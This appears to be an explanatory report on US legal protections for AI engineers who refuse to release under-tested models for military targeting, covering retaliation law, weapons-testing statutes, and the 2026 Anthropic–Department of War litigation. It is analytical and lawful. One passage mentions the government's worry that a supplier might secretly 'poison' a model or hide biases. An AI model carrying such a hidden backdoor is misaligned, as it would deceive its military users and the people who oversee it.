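# Legal protection for AI researchers who refuse to release inadequately tested models for military use

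## How a researcher can be pressed to release a model, and what kinds of protection exist

The US military buys AI models from private companies, whose employees help decide when a model is ready for release. Release here means any step in providing a model to a customer, including approving its test results, delivering it and switching on access. An engineer may think a model needs more testing before soldiers rely on it, while her manager, the customer or the government wants it sooner. In the United States, whether her employer can dismiss her for refusing to help release it depends on who employs her, what she said and to whom, and whether any statute covers her refusal.

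### The chain from AI company to military user

A military AI project usually involves four kinds of organisation. The AI company trains the model. A prime contractor, the firm that holds the main contract with the military, builds the model into a larger system. A cloud provider supplies the secure computers it runs on, and a military office pays for the work and approves the result for use. In November 2024, Anthropic joined the software contractor Palantir and Amazon Web Services to offer its Claude models to US defence and intelligence agencies (Open, *The Claude War*). The military can also contract with AI companies directly, as the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2025) did in July 2025 with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, with a ceiling of $200 million each.

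The first person who can refuse is usually an evaluation engineer at the AI company. She tests the model and may have to sign off on it, which means formally stating, under her own name, that it has met its tests or standards. A colleague then delivers the model to the military or the prime contractor, and someone later switches on access for users. For example, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Pentagon officials announced on 31 August 2026 that xAI's Grok and OpenAI's ChatGPT had become available on the military's own AI portal.

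Anthropic's 2026 lawsuit against the Department of War, as the US Department of Defense has called itself since September 2025, produced an unusually detailed record of what happens to Claude between delivery and use. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, describes how cloud providers and the Department run their own security tests and evaluations on each new Claude model before the Department approves it for operations. They give the model prompts that imitate real tasks and compare its behaviour with baselines and with human responses. Anthropic does not perform or supervise this work. Once the model is in place, the company cannot access it, alter it or shut it down, and correcting it requires training a new model to replace it.

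For an engineer at such a company, the last useful time to refuse is before delivery, although a supplier that runs its model on its own servers could still withdraw it afterwards. Her employer can also reasonably argue that her signature is only one safeguard among several, because the military does its own tests later. The strength of that argument depends on how much the military's testers rely on the company's results. Jack Shanahan, who led an earlier Pentagon AI office, told DefenseScoop that officials should have acknowledged working closely with the four companies to understand how they test their models, which suggests at least some reliance.

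### How pressure reaches one person

Most pressure probably comes as a delivery date. A customer wants the model by a certain week, a manager passes the date on, and the test plan has to fit the time that remains. Demand is strong. Palantir's Maven Smart System combines intelligence data and speeds up the choice of targets, and by September 2026 its users were working with ChatGPT and Grok (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). A senior Pentagon official said the number of users had grown from about 50,000 in January 2026 to more than 100,000 that September, and that commands wanted to sign up "as quickly as they can" (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*).

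Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer at the AI Now Institute and a critic of military AI, told DefenseScoop that testing and risk assessment typically take much longer than the timescales of the four 2025 contracts. She was describing the general pace of the contracts and did not identify a model that skipped its tests, but someone working at that pace might be asked to skip them.

The customer may also press engineers directly, since those who work closely with it hear its impatience first-hand. For *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, Biddle (2026) drew on more than 400 pages of contract records and found an information-sharing provision in all four agreements. Sophia Goodfriend, a Cambridge researcher he interviewed, described engineers "working in lockstep" with the Department.

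Researchers also face indirect pressure when their company fears losing a contract or worse. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California recorded that in February 2026 the Secretary of War threatened to bar Anthropic from defence work, or to compel its services under the Defense Production Act, unless it accepted an "any lawful use" clause. Such a clause lets the military use a supplier's AI for any purpose the law allows. A threat like this gives managers a strong reason to overrule an employee who objects to a release, even though it isn't aimed at individual employees.

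Security clearances are another source of leverage. A clearance is the government's permission to see classified information, and a researcher who loses hers cannot do classified work, even if her employer values her highly. The employer can then truthfully say that it has no job for her. Companies need clearance too, and Anthropic's took 18 months of vetting.

### An invented example

The following invented case tests each law in turn. An evaluation engineer in the United States works for an AI company that supplies a prime contractor. Her team is testing a model that will identify military targets. The team has run 300 of its 2,000 planned test scenarios when her manager, who has a delivery date to meet, tells her to sign off. She writes back that the results do not support a sign-off, and she declines to give one. She holds a security clearance, and nothing in her contract limits the company's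 power to dismiss her.

The model has passed all 300 scenarios the team has run. She has no proof that it is dangerous, but she objects that nobody knows whether it is. If the team picked the 300 at random, the result suggests, with 95 per cent confidence, that the model would fail no more than about 18 of the full 2,000, and her manager might call that good enough. If the team ran the easy scenarios first, the passes are poor evidence of how the model would perform in smoke, darkness or a street full of civilians. Under many laws, it matters whether a worker had a reasonable belief, one that a person with the same training and information could sensibly hold even if it proves wrong. Whether her belief is reasonable could depend on how the team chose the 300.

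### Four kinds of protection

The engineer did two things: she told her manager about a problem, and she withheld her signature. The law often treats these differently.

Whistleblowing laws protect people for reporting wrongdoing or danger to someone able to act on it, inside or outside the organisation. Their main purpose is to get information out, and *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) presents them as an instrument of transparency, alongside third-party evaluation. Such a law might cover the engineer's message, but her manager could read it and still tell her to sign. If she refused again, the company could say that it dismissed her for disobedience, not for the message.

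When a refusal is protected, the law forbids the employer to punish the person for declining the task. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration, the federal agency that investigates many retaliation complaints, treats refusal to work as protected under a number of statutes if it meets certain conditions, which can be stricter than those for a report. A reasonable belief is generally enough, but one trucking provision protects a refusal only if driving would actually have broken a safety rule. Many refusal rights grew out of danger to the worker herself, which makes them harder to apply to an engineer who fears that a model will misidentify a target and endanger someone else. If she argues instead that the release is unlawful, she needs to point to a rule that requires the missing tests.

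Conscientious objection rests on moral or religious conviction, whether or not the task is unsafe or unlawful. It would suit a colleague who refuses all work on target identification, but it fits the engineer poorly because she would presumably sign if the other 1,700 scenarios went well.

The law can also protect a role by forbidding others to interfere with the judgement of the person who holds it. Finance has a role similar to hers. Trevor Murray, a research strategist at the securities firm UBS, had to certify under federal rules that his market reports were independent and reflected his own views. According to Justia's summary of *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC* (2024), two leaders of the trading desk pressed him to make the reports more helpful to their business, and his supervisor told him to write what the business line wanted. A rule of this kind makes the pressure itself improper,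 before anybody has lost a job. But it covers only the roles that lawmakers have named, and when UBS dismissed Murray, he sued under a whistleblowing statute, claiming he had been fired for reporting the pressure.

### At-will employment and the retaliation claim

Specific legal protections matter so much in the United States because employment there is at will by default, so an employer may dismiss a worker for any reason the law does not forbid. Montana is the one state that broadly departs from this rule. Individual contracts and union agreements can require good cause, and many state courts let a worker sue over a dismissal that offends public policy, such as one for refusing to commit a crime. Otherwise a dismissal can be unfair and still lawful, so a researcher who challenges one has to show that a specific prohibition covers her case. British law and most European systems generally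 require the employer to have a fair reason, though often only after a qualifying period.

That case is a claim of retaliation, meaning dismissal, demotion, blacklisting or other punishment for a report or refusal. OSHA's *Elements of a Whistleblower Complaint* (2025) lists four elements common to the 25 statutes the agency handles. Other retaliation laws follow much the same pattern.

The worker must first show a protected act. For the engineer this is likely to be the hardest step, for the reasons above.

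The engineer must then show that her employer knew of it. Suspicion is enough, according to OSHA, and in a small work group investigators can generally infer knowledge. The deciding manager's ignorance is no defense for the company if he acted on the advice of a supervisor who knew and wanted her punished. She should be able to prove knowledge easily, because she wrote to the person who gave the order.

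An employer's action counts as punishment if it could discourage a reasonable employee from speaking up or refusing. Dismissal clearly qualifies, and a transfer to duller work, a threat, or a warning to other employers not to hire the researcher may also qualify. If she walks out after a protected refusal and the company records this as a resignation without asking whether she meant to resign, that may also count as dismissal.

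Finally, there must be a causal link between the researcher's act and the punishment. Managers rarely put a retaliatory motive in writing, so investigators look at timing, hostile remarks, how the employer treated similar staff who kept quiet, and whether its explanation has changed. Statutes differ on how strong the link must be and on what the employer must prove in its defence.

| Test | What the worker must show | What defeats the claim |
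|---|---|---|
| But-for cause | Without the protected act, the employer would not have punished her. It need not be the only reason. | She fails to prove this. |
| Motivating factor | The act was a substantial factor. | The employer would more likely than not have done the same anyway. |
| Contributing factor | The act played some part, alone or with other factors. | The employer proves by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same anyway. |

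OSHA explains that "clear and convincing" evidence shows something to be highly probable or reasonably certain. Suppose the engineer's company lays off a tenth of its staff two months after her refusal. Her last performance review was mediocre, her manager mentioned the refusal when he drew up the list, and nobody can tell whether she would have been laid off without it. She loses under a but-for test because she can't prove that she would have kept her job if she hadn't refused. Under the contributing-factor test, she has shown that the refusal played a part, so the company must provide clear and convincing evidence that it would have laid her off anyway, which it can't do.

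The company's defence also depends on which act the statute protects. Saying "We dismissed her because she would not sign" is close to a confession if the statute protects refusal, but it is the company's best defence if the statute protects only her message.

In Murray's case, UBS argued that the contributing-factor test required him to prove retaliatory intent, something like ill will on his supervisor's part. A unanimous Supreme Court disagreed in 2024. According to Justia, Murray had to show only that his report contributed to his dismissal, and UBS could then defend itself by showing that it would have dismissed an otherwise identical employee who had made no report. This would help the engineer a good deal, because her manager may like and respect her but want someone in the job who will sign.

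Courts disagree about what "contributing" means. The judge at Murray's trial told the jury to ask whether his report "tended to affect in any way" the decision to dismiss him, and the jury found for him. In *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC* (2025), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit threw out the resulting $903,300 award, with one judge dissenting. The majority held that a contributing factor must actually cause or help to cause the dismissal. If a firm merely consults its lawyers about the risk of a lawsuit before dismissing a whistleblower, the report has affected the decision without helping to cause it. Other federal appeals courts, including the one that covers California, have used the looser wording, as does OSHA, though the majority pointed out that none of those courts had been deciding what to tell a jury. The Supreme Court declined to take up the question on 24 November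 2025, according to SCOTUSblog's *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC* (2025), so for now an engineer in San Francisco may face an easier test than one in New York.

Even a good claim can take years. OSHA's *What to Expect During a Whistleblower Investigation* explains that, under most of the statutes the agency handles, it investigates and sends both sides its findings, and either side can then ask for a hearing before an administrative judge. Under a few, including the general workplace safety law, a worker whose complaint OSHA upholds still depends on the Department of Labor to go to court. Murray lost his job in early 2012. He won before a jury and once before the Supreme Court, but he had lost the award by the time the Court declined to hear his later appeal, almost fourteen years after he lost his job.

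## Which rules require the US military to test AI before using it

The engineer's team has 1,700 test scenarios left to run, and she can call the release unlawful only if some rule requires them. American law has no general definition of an adequately tested AI model. Congress has prescribed tests for certain weapons, the Department of War prescribes others in its own policies, and a contract may require the supplier to complete a test plan. Only Congress can repeal a statute, but the Secretary of War can rewrite or waive a policy, and the parties to a contract can amend it. A right to refuse unlawful orders would therefore do little to protect the engineer if only a policy required the missing tests and the Secretary had already waived it.

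### What the testing statutes cover

The main testing statutes are in Title 10 of the United States Code, which governs the armed forces. Under Section 4171, a major weapon programme may not go beyond low-rate production, the small early batches, until it has completed initial operational testing. This means testing the system under realistic conditions with the people who will use it, and computer simulation alone does not count. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, a senior Pentagon official, approves the test plan beforehand and later reports to the Secretary and Congress on whether the tests were adequate and whether the weapon is effective and suitable for combat.

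This scheme is a poor fit for a general-purpose language model bought as a service. The statute applies to weapon systems, and generally only to those that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop or billions to buy. The four AI contracts of July 2025 each had a ceiling of $200 million. The testing deadline also depends on factory production, and a company can supply a model to every soldier in the Army without moving from low-rate to full-rate production. Congress also provided in 2019 that software acquired through a special fast pathway does not count as a major programme unless a senior official directs otherwise. In March 2025, Secretary Pete Hegseth told the Department to prefer that pathway for software.

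The statute can still apply to a model indirectly. If the prime contractor builds the model into a new armed drone that qualifies as a major programme, the drone must go through operational tests with the model installed. The Director can also choose to oversee smaller programmes. The engineer's 2,000 scenarios would be her company's own checks before the military begins its tests, and section 4171 sets no minimum number for them. They would not count as operational tests because, with a narrow exception, section 4171 bars the contractor's employees from operational testing so that the company doesn't evaluate its own product. The section also covers cases where the military uses a weapon before its tests are finished, and requires the Director to report as soon as practicable.

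### The Bradley and the live-fire law

Section 4172, the live-fire law, comes no closer to covering a language model, but it grew out of a dispute much like the engineer's. In the early 1980s James Burton, an Air Force colonel who oversaw weapons tests in the Office of the Secretary of Defense, wanted to know what would happen to soldiers if an anti-tank weapon hit their Bradley, the Army's new armoured troop carrier. He proposed firing Soviet-type weapons at Bradleys loaded with fuel and ammunition as they would be in combat. The Army preferred computer models and tests on vehicles without a full load. Its analysts argued that destroying a few complete vehicles would cost a great deal and yield little data, but Burton thought the Army was avoiding a result it did not want.

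His superiors tried to transfer him to Alaska in 1984 but gave up after members of Congress objected. In 1986 they gave him a choice between another transfer and retirement, and he retired. Congress passed the live-fire law that autumn. The law bars major systems that protect their users in combat, such as tanks and troop carriers, from going beyond low-rate production until the military has fired realistic munitions at them. It also requires lethality tests for major munitions and missiles. The Secretary can waive full live-fire testing by certifying to Congress, early in the programme, that it would be unreasonably expensive and impractical. The Army went on to fire at loaded Bradleys and gave later versions more armour and liners that catch fragments.

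Congress used this law to make Burton's kind of test compulsory, not to protect him or give the next tester a right to refuse. A tester today doesn't have to persuade her superiors that a live-fire test is worthwhile, and a programme manager who wants to skip it needs the Secretary to tell Congress why. This approach suits tests that lawmakers can describe in advance. "Shoot at the loaded vehicle" has remained a sensible instruction for forty years, but it is harder to write an equivalent for an AI model that its maker replaces every few months.

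A testing duty also depends on people who can enforce it. Congress created the Director's post in 1983 and had the Director report directly to the Secretary, so that officials running a weapon programme could not soften the findings. On 28 May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to shrink from 94 staff to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader. He said a review had found redundant functions that no statute required. The office kept its statutory duties, with about half as many people to carry them out. The cut probably matters more for AI than for tanks, because the Director generally oversees a cheap software programme only if he chooses to, and a short-staffed office can easily decline. The Pentagon's 2026 budget request would then cut the office's funding by two-thirds, according to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026).

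### Directive 3000.09

The Department's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, comes closest to a testing rule for AI in weapons. It covers autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human action once activated, and semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that a person has selected. Both must go through rigorous hardware and software checks, followed by realistic developmental and operational tests. Autonomous weapons, apart from some defensive and non-lethal kinds, also need approval from three senior officials before development and again before fielding. The Deputy Secretary can waive that approval, but not the required legal review, when the military need is urgent.

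Whether the directive covers the engineer's model depends on where the prime contractor puts it. If the model finds and ranks targets inside a weapon and a person chooses among them, it is part of a semi-autonomous system, so the testing rule applies but the senior review does not. If analysts use the same model at their desks to draw up target lists, it is planning software and probably falls outside the directive. Much of the military's current use of language models seems to be of this kind. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) cites a sworn declaration by the Pentagon's chief AI officer about the 2026 war with Iran. He stated that a government version of Grok had contributed to workflows in the Maven Smart System that sent more than 2,000 munitions to 2,000 targets within 96 hours.

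The directive is also only policy. It binds the Department's own personnel, and suppliers only through contracts. The January 2023 version was still the latest on 5 June 2026, when President Trump ordered the Pentagon to rewrite the directive.

### The January 2026 memorandum

Hegseth had set the direction five months earlier, in the Department of War's (2026) AI strategy memorandum of 9 January. Under the heading "Speed Wins", he told senior leaders that moving too slowly was a greater risk than "imperfect alignment", where alignment means how reliably a model does what people intend. He ordered the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office to arrange for military users to get the latest models within 30 days of public release, and made this a primary criterion for buying models in future. The office must also measure how quickly its flagship projects deploy AI and report the results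 every month.

The 30-day period starts at public release, so a company can test a model for as long as it likes before then. The time pressure comes after release, when the company may be adapting the model for military use while the cloud provider and the Department wait to run their own tests. A supplier that takes 60 days to finish this stage risks losing the next contract to one that takes 30.

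Hegseth called for the Department to eliminate blockers to data sharing, security approvals, "test and evaluation and certification", contracting and hiring, and to other policies that inhibit rapid fielding. The sentence is badly worded and ambiguous. He may have wanted officials to remove whatever slows testing down, or he may have counted testing among the things that slow fielding down. The phrase "other policies that inhibit" supports the second reading. Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* reports a speech in which he used similar wording, so the speech doesn't settle the question.

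The memorandum set up a Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement that is not in a statute. On its face, that power covers Directive 3000.09 and the Department's procedures for evaluating new models, but not sections 4171 and 4172.

There is a reasonable case for moving faster, because models improve so quickly that a year-long trial could end after the model it tested has fallen out of use. Meanwhile, soldiers waiting for a newer model have to keep using the old one despite its mistakes. Hegseth instead wants continuous experimentation in the field, with feedback from operators within days. This should quickly show whether a tool is slow, confusing or useless, but it is a poor way to find rare errors in identifying targets. The people who approved a strike may never learn that the target was wrong, or may learn it only after the strike.

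The memorandum also required every contract for AI services to include "any lawful use" wording within 180 days, by 8 July 2026. The law requires little testing, and a use is lawful without tests if no statute requires them. A supplier that accepts the clause can therefore no longer prohibit such a use on the grounds that its own tests don't yet support it. Anthropic and the Department had a dispute over much the same point.

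### What the Department tests in practice

The military and its cloud providers test new models before use, whether or not a statute requires it, and their evaluations of Claude had some influence in Anthropic's lawsuit. The government argued that Anthropic might hide biases in a model. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California noted that the government's record contained no explanation of why the military's own tests would fail to detect such biases.

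The court was concerned with sabotage, not with the engineer's question of whether her model can tell a bus from a missile launcher through smoke. Federal information security law requires agencies to test the security of their systems, but no equivalent statute sets a minimum accuracy or a minimum number of realistic trials for a language model that the military buys as a service. The Department largely decides for itself how much accuracy testing is enough.

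| Rule | Testing required | Does it cover a language model bought as a service? | Who can relax it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 4171 (operational testing) | Realistic field tests before full-rate production of major weapons | Usually only as part of a major weapon | Congress |
| Section 4172 (live fire) | Firing munitions at protective vehicles and platforms; lethality tests of munitions | No | Congress, or the Secretary by certifying to Congress |
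| Directive 3000.09 | Software checks and realistic tests of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons | Only as part of a weapon | The Secretary |
| The Department's model evaluations | Security tests and prompts that imitate real tasks | Yes | The Department, except where security law applies |

### The 2026 proposals

In 2026 several senators tried to put testing rules for military AI into statute, where the Barrier Removal Board could not waive them. The proposal with the best prospects was in the Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the annual defence authorisation bill. Liang says it would turn the 2023 directive's review process into law. The committee finished its draft on 10 June, five days after Trump ordered the directive rewritten. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation would have to ensure that the systems covered work "in realistic operational environments against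 adaptive adversaries", even though the Pentagon wanted to cut the office's budget by two-thirds. The Department would keep a record of failures and near misses. Most of these rules came from a bill by two Democrats, Chris Coons and Jack Reed, and the committee's Republican majority accepted them.

The House Armed Services Committee's bill takes a lighter approach. It would tell the Pentagon to update its own policy, which the Secretary could then change again. But it would cover more kinds of software. An amendment quoted in Inside Unmanned Systems' *Senate Panel Would Authorize New Four-Star Command for Autonomous Systems* extends the policy to AI meant to "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about using force, including target development. That would include the analysts' desktop software. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, called the extension to mission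 planning a "big change" in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. The House also wanted speed, and a subcommittee draft put a "rapid deployment framework" for AI models directly before the section on updating the policy.

Two senators proposed more detailed duties in separate bills. Adam Schiff's HALO Act, or *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), would require realistic operational testing of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons that use AI for targeting, "regardless of the acquisition pathway". The requirement would therefore apply to software that now avoids the Title 10 tests. Tests would have to include realistic civilian activity, and later changes to a system would need appropriate further testing. The bill would cover the engineer's model if it formed part of a weapon, even if a person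 chose the targets.

Kirsten Gillibrand's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026) would apply to uses of AI whether or not the software is part of a weapon. Recommending targets for lethal operations would count as a high-consequence use. Before the military could deploy AI operationally for such a use, an official of at least Under Secretary rank, or the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, would have to determine in writing that the Department had completed realistic testing. A manager at an AI company could not dismiss the official who made that determination. Congress would normally receive a summary of the tests 15 days before each category of use was first deployed, or within 48 hours afterwards in extraordinary circumstances.

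These bills barely define how much testing is enough. Gillibrand's requires tests "sufficient to assess" performance and reliability, so the engineer and her manager could still disagree about the 300 scenarios. Just Security finds the same problem in the Coons–Reed bill, which does not necessarily specify what to test, what score to require or who should do the testing.

Elissa Slotkin's AI Guardrails Act contains a more definite standard. Just Security points out that the bill requires evidence that AI systems for the use of force make errors no more often than trained human operators. The bill is mainly a set of bans, however. *AI Guardrails Act*, a summary from the senator's office, lists three prohibited uses: launching nuclear weapons, domestic mass surveillance, and lethal autonomous weapons without human involvement.

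Maven would have failed that standard in its early tests. It identified tanks correctly 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts, and its accuracy fell to 30 per cent in snow. The engineer's model might pass. Suppose trained analysts get 16 per cent of her scenarios wrong, or 320 of the 2,000. If her team chose its 300 at random, the model would probably fail no more than about 18 of the 2,000, so her manager could say that it had already met the legal standard with 1,700 scenarios still to run. He could not say this if the team had left the snow and smoke scenarios until last. A numerical standard would therefore help her in some cases and hurt her in others, because it would replace her professional judgement about how much testing is enough.

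The testing duties in the Schiff and Gillibrand bills fall on the Department, which must meet them before fielding or operational deployment. A company that delivered an under-tested model would not break them, because the military could still run the tests after delivery. If the engineer objected that deploying the model in its present state would be unlawful, her manager could reply that he was asking her only to send it to the people whose job is to test it. Her argument would be stronger if she could show that those people planned to rely on her signature instead of doing their own tests, and stronger still if the signature certified tests that her team had not run.

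None of these proposals was law in early December 2026. The House had passed its defence bill on 22 July, and on 8 December the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a negotiated text based on the two chambers' versions. Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026) reported that differences remained. The House text of the same day, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), has a section on the testing Director's deputies and annual reports, and another that revises an alternative testing pathway for designated programmes. An engineer who refused to release a model that week could not yet have relied on the Senate committee's criteria for testing AI, whether or not the negotiators kept them.

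## Anthropic and the Department of War in 2026

Because the law requires so little testing, a supplier that thinks its model is unready for some military use must rely mainly on its contract to prevent that use. Anthropic's contract terms had kept Claude out of two kinds of military work since 2024. The Department of War told Anthropic to drop those terms, and Anthropic refused, partly because it judged that Claude could not do the work safely. The government then tried to cut the company off from federal business. Two courts have ruled on this response under different statutes, and they disagree about why the government acted.

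### The two restrictions

Anthropic gave military users looser terms than the public. By January 2026 military users could use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and for offensive cyber operations, but not for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these limits and could not directly see how the Department of War used the model. In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Department discussed putting Claude on the Department's AI portal, and the Department asked for a contract covering "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

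Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, explained why in emails to Emil Michael, the Under Secretary of War for Research and Engineering. He wrote that, based on its training and testing, Claude was not safe for either use. He said Claude could not yet operate autonomous weapons reliably and that a mistake could be grave. On surveillance, he worried that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended, and that existing law did not account for what AI makes possible. On 15 January he told Michael that the limits came from the company's knowledge of its models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes", and that he was not second-guessing how the Department ran its operations.

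The company also said that dropping the limits would "contradict our deeply held values". Its refusal was therefore partly a safety judgement and partly something close to conscientious objection. Better test results might have resolved its objection to autonomous weapons, but probably not its objection to surveillance.

### The ultimatum and the designation

Amodei met Secretary Hegseth on 24 February. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but he said that other suppliers had never raised them and that no supplier would hold a veto over the Department. He did not say that Claude was unsafe or insecure. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk or might use the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law on military supply, to compel it to provide Claude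 without restrictions. The designation would label Anthropic a danger to national security, even though compelling it to provide Claude implied that the Department considered it essential.

Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. He said the company could not agree "in good conscience", and that current technology could not handle some uses safely and reliably.

About an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving agencies such as the Department of War six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. As worded, this would have barred military suppliers from using Claude even for work unrelated to their military contracts, such as payroll.

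The formal paperwork came afterwards. Michael wrote a four-page risk memorandum dated 2 March, Hegseth signed the designation on 3 March, and Anthropic received it on 4 March. That day Michael emailed Amodei about the contract they were still negotiating and said "I think we are very close here".

Hegseth had used two statutes, and challenges to them go to different courts. Anthropic filed both cases on 9 March.

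| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who may pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Conduct covered | Sabotage, malicious functions or other subversion of a national security system | Sabotage, malicious functions, data extraction or other manipulation of information technology |
| Warning to the supplier | The statute does not require one | Notice and a chance to respond, which the agency can postpone in an urgent case |
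| Where a supplier sues | Federal district court | Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit |
| Result for Anthropic | Won on 27 August 2026 | Lost on 25 September 2026 |

### Judge Lin's ruling in California

Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures in March. In August she gave final judgment without a trial because the important facts were not in dispute. Her main finding was that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its speech. Anthropic had to show that it had engaged in protected speech and that the government's measures would deter an ordinary person from speaking. To decide whether the speech had caused the measures, Lin used a test that is broadly the same as the motivating-factor test from employment law.

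The government argued that a contract negotiation isn't speech, and that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused in silence. Lin rejected both arguments. The restrictions had been in place for two years, during which the Department had cleared the company for top-secret work and praised its product. Nobody in government had recorded a supply chain concern until the dispute became public. Hegseth attacked the company's "sanctimonious rhetoric" in his announcement, and Michael said in his memorandum that the risk had grown as Anthropic became more hostile in the press. Employees who sue over a dismissal will rarely have such strong evidence of motive.

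Lin also found that the government had denied Anthropic due process, which normally requires notice of the accusations and a chance to respond before the government takes away a party's legal rights and damages its reputation. Anthropic learned the factual basis for the designation only after it sued. An earlier hearing could have corrected a basic mistake in Michael's memorandum, the assumption that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude in the middle of an operation. The government dropped that point during the case and argued instead that Anthropic might one day supply a new model that it had secretly "poisoned".

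Third, Lin found that the designation breached section 3252. According to Lawfare, Congress passed that law after a foreign intelligence service used a USB drive to get into classified networks, and the law's key terms are "espionage verbs". Lin held that the section covers covert acts by an adversary, not a supplier's open insistence on contract terms. Hegseth had also failed to explain to Congress why milder measures would not work. The Department's own rules required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it instead, while negotiating the contract. The government did not defend Hegseth's ban on all commercial dealings and conceded that no statute authorised it.

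Lin protected Anthropic from punishment but left the Department free to stop buying Claude, so the company has no right to keep the military as a customer on its own terms.

### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

The federal appeals court in Washington was less sympathetic, and in April it refused to suspend the section 4713 designation while it considered the case. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the judges weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial management of how the Department obtains AI during a war. *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the Department reaffirmed the designation on 3 June and that Anthropic filed a second petition against that decision.

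On 25 September the court rejected both petitions by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion and Judge Neomi Rao joined it. As quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), they held that the Department had "ample support" for concluding that keeping Claude in its systems, whether the Department or its contractors had put it there, was a national security risk covered by the statute. In their view, the Secretary was responsible for weighing the risks of a new technology, and he had stayed within statutory and constitutional limits.

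The majority also disagreed with Lin about the cause. It attributed the designation to the company's refusal of contract terms, not to its speech, according to Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026). On procedure, Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) reports that the court accepted that the Secretary could act at once on urgent national security grounds.

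The judges' questions at the hearing on 19 May suggest that Claude's unpredictability worried them. Katsas suggested setting aside the government's rhetoric and the supposed kill switch, because the Department would still have an unpredictable model. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box". But every large AI model is unpredictable in this sense, as Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) also noted.

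Anthropic had itself cited Claude's unpredictability when it refused to let the Department use the model in autonomous weapons. Anthropic saw this as a reason not to use Claude for certain tasks, but the Department concluded that it should not depend on the company. If unpredictability is enough to exclude a supplier, the Department could exclude almost any AI company, and more easily if the company is candid about its model's limits. This gives suppliers a reason not to disclose weak test results.

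Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented over the statutory definition of a supply chain risk. At the hearing, she had called the Department's actions "spectacular overreach" (Whitford, 2026, *US panel weighs if Anthropic risk finding within bounds or ‘spectacular overreach’*). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse reports that she argued Anthropic "did fall within" the definition, but this is presumably an error for "did not", since the wording as given would support the majority's result.

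The two rulings are partly compatible, because Anthropic could fall outside a statute about adversaries and still come under one that covers "any person" who might manipulate a system. They are much harder to reconcile on the First Amendment, because Lin attributed the government's actions to Anthropic's speech, while the majority attributed them to its refusal. The engineer's employer could make the same distinction between her message and her refusal.

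On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's complaint that the decision gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility. Anthropic also argued that he had skipped the notice and the chance to respond that Congress required. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, criticises the ruling for broadening what counts as a supply chain risk and leaving contractors uncertain.

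The petition was still pending on 20 November. Morse expects the court to grant it because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. That is a small sample, and full courts seldom rehear cases.

In California, the government had appealed Lin's temporary order to the Ninth Circuit on 2 April. Both sides asked that court to wait for the D.C. Circuit's decision, and it agreed. Lin's final judgment has since replaced the temporary order, so the government would have to overturn that judgment to revive the wider measures. For now, the Department can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work on them, but Lin's ruling prevents it from enforcing the ban on unrelated business. The ruling also bars most of the agencies Anthropic sued from carrying out the President's order.

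### Does a supplier with conditions hold a veto?

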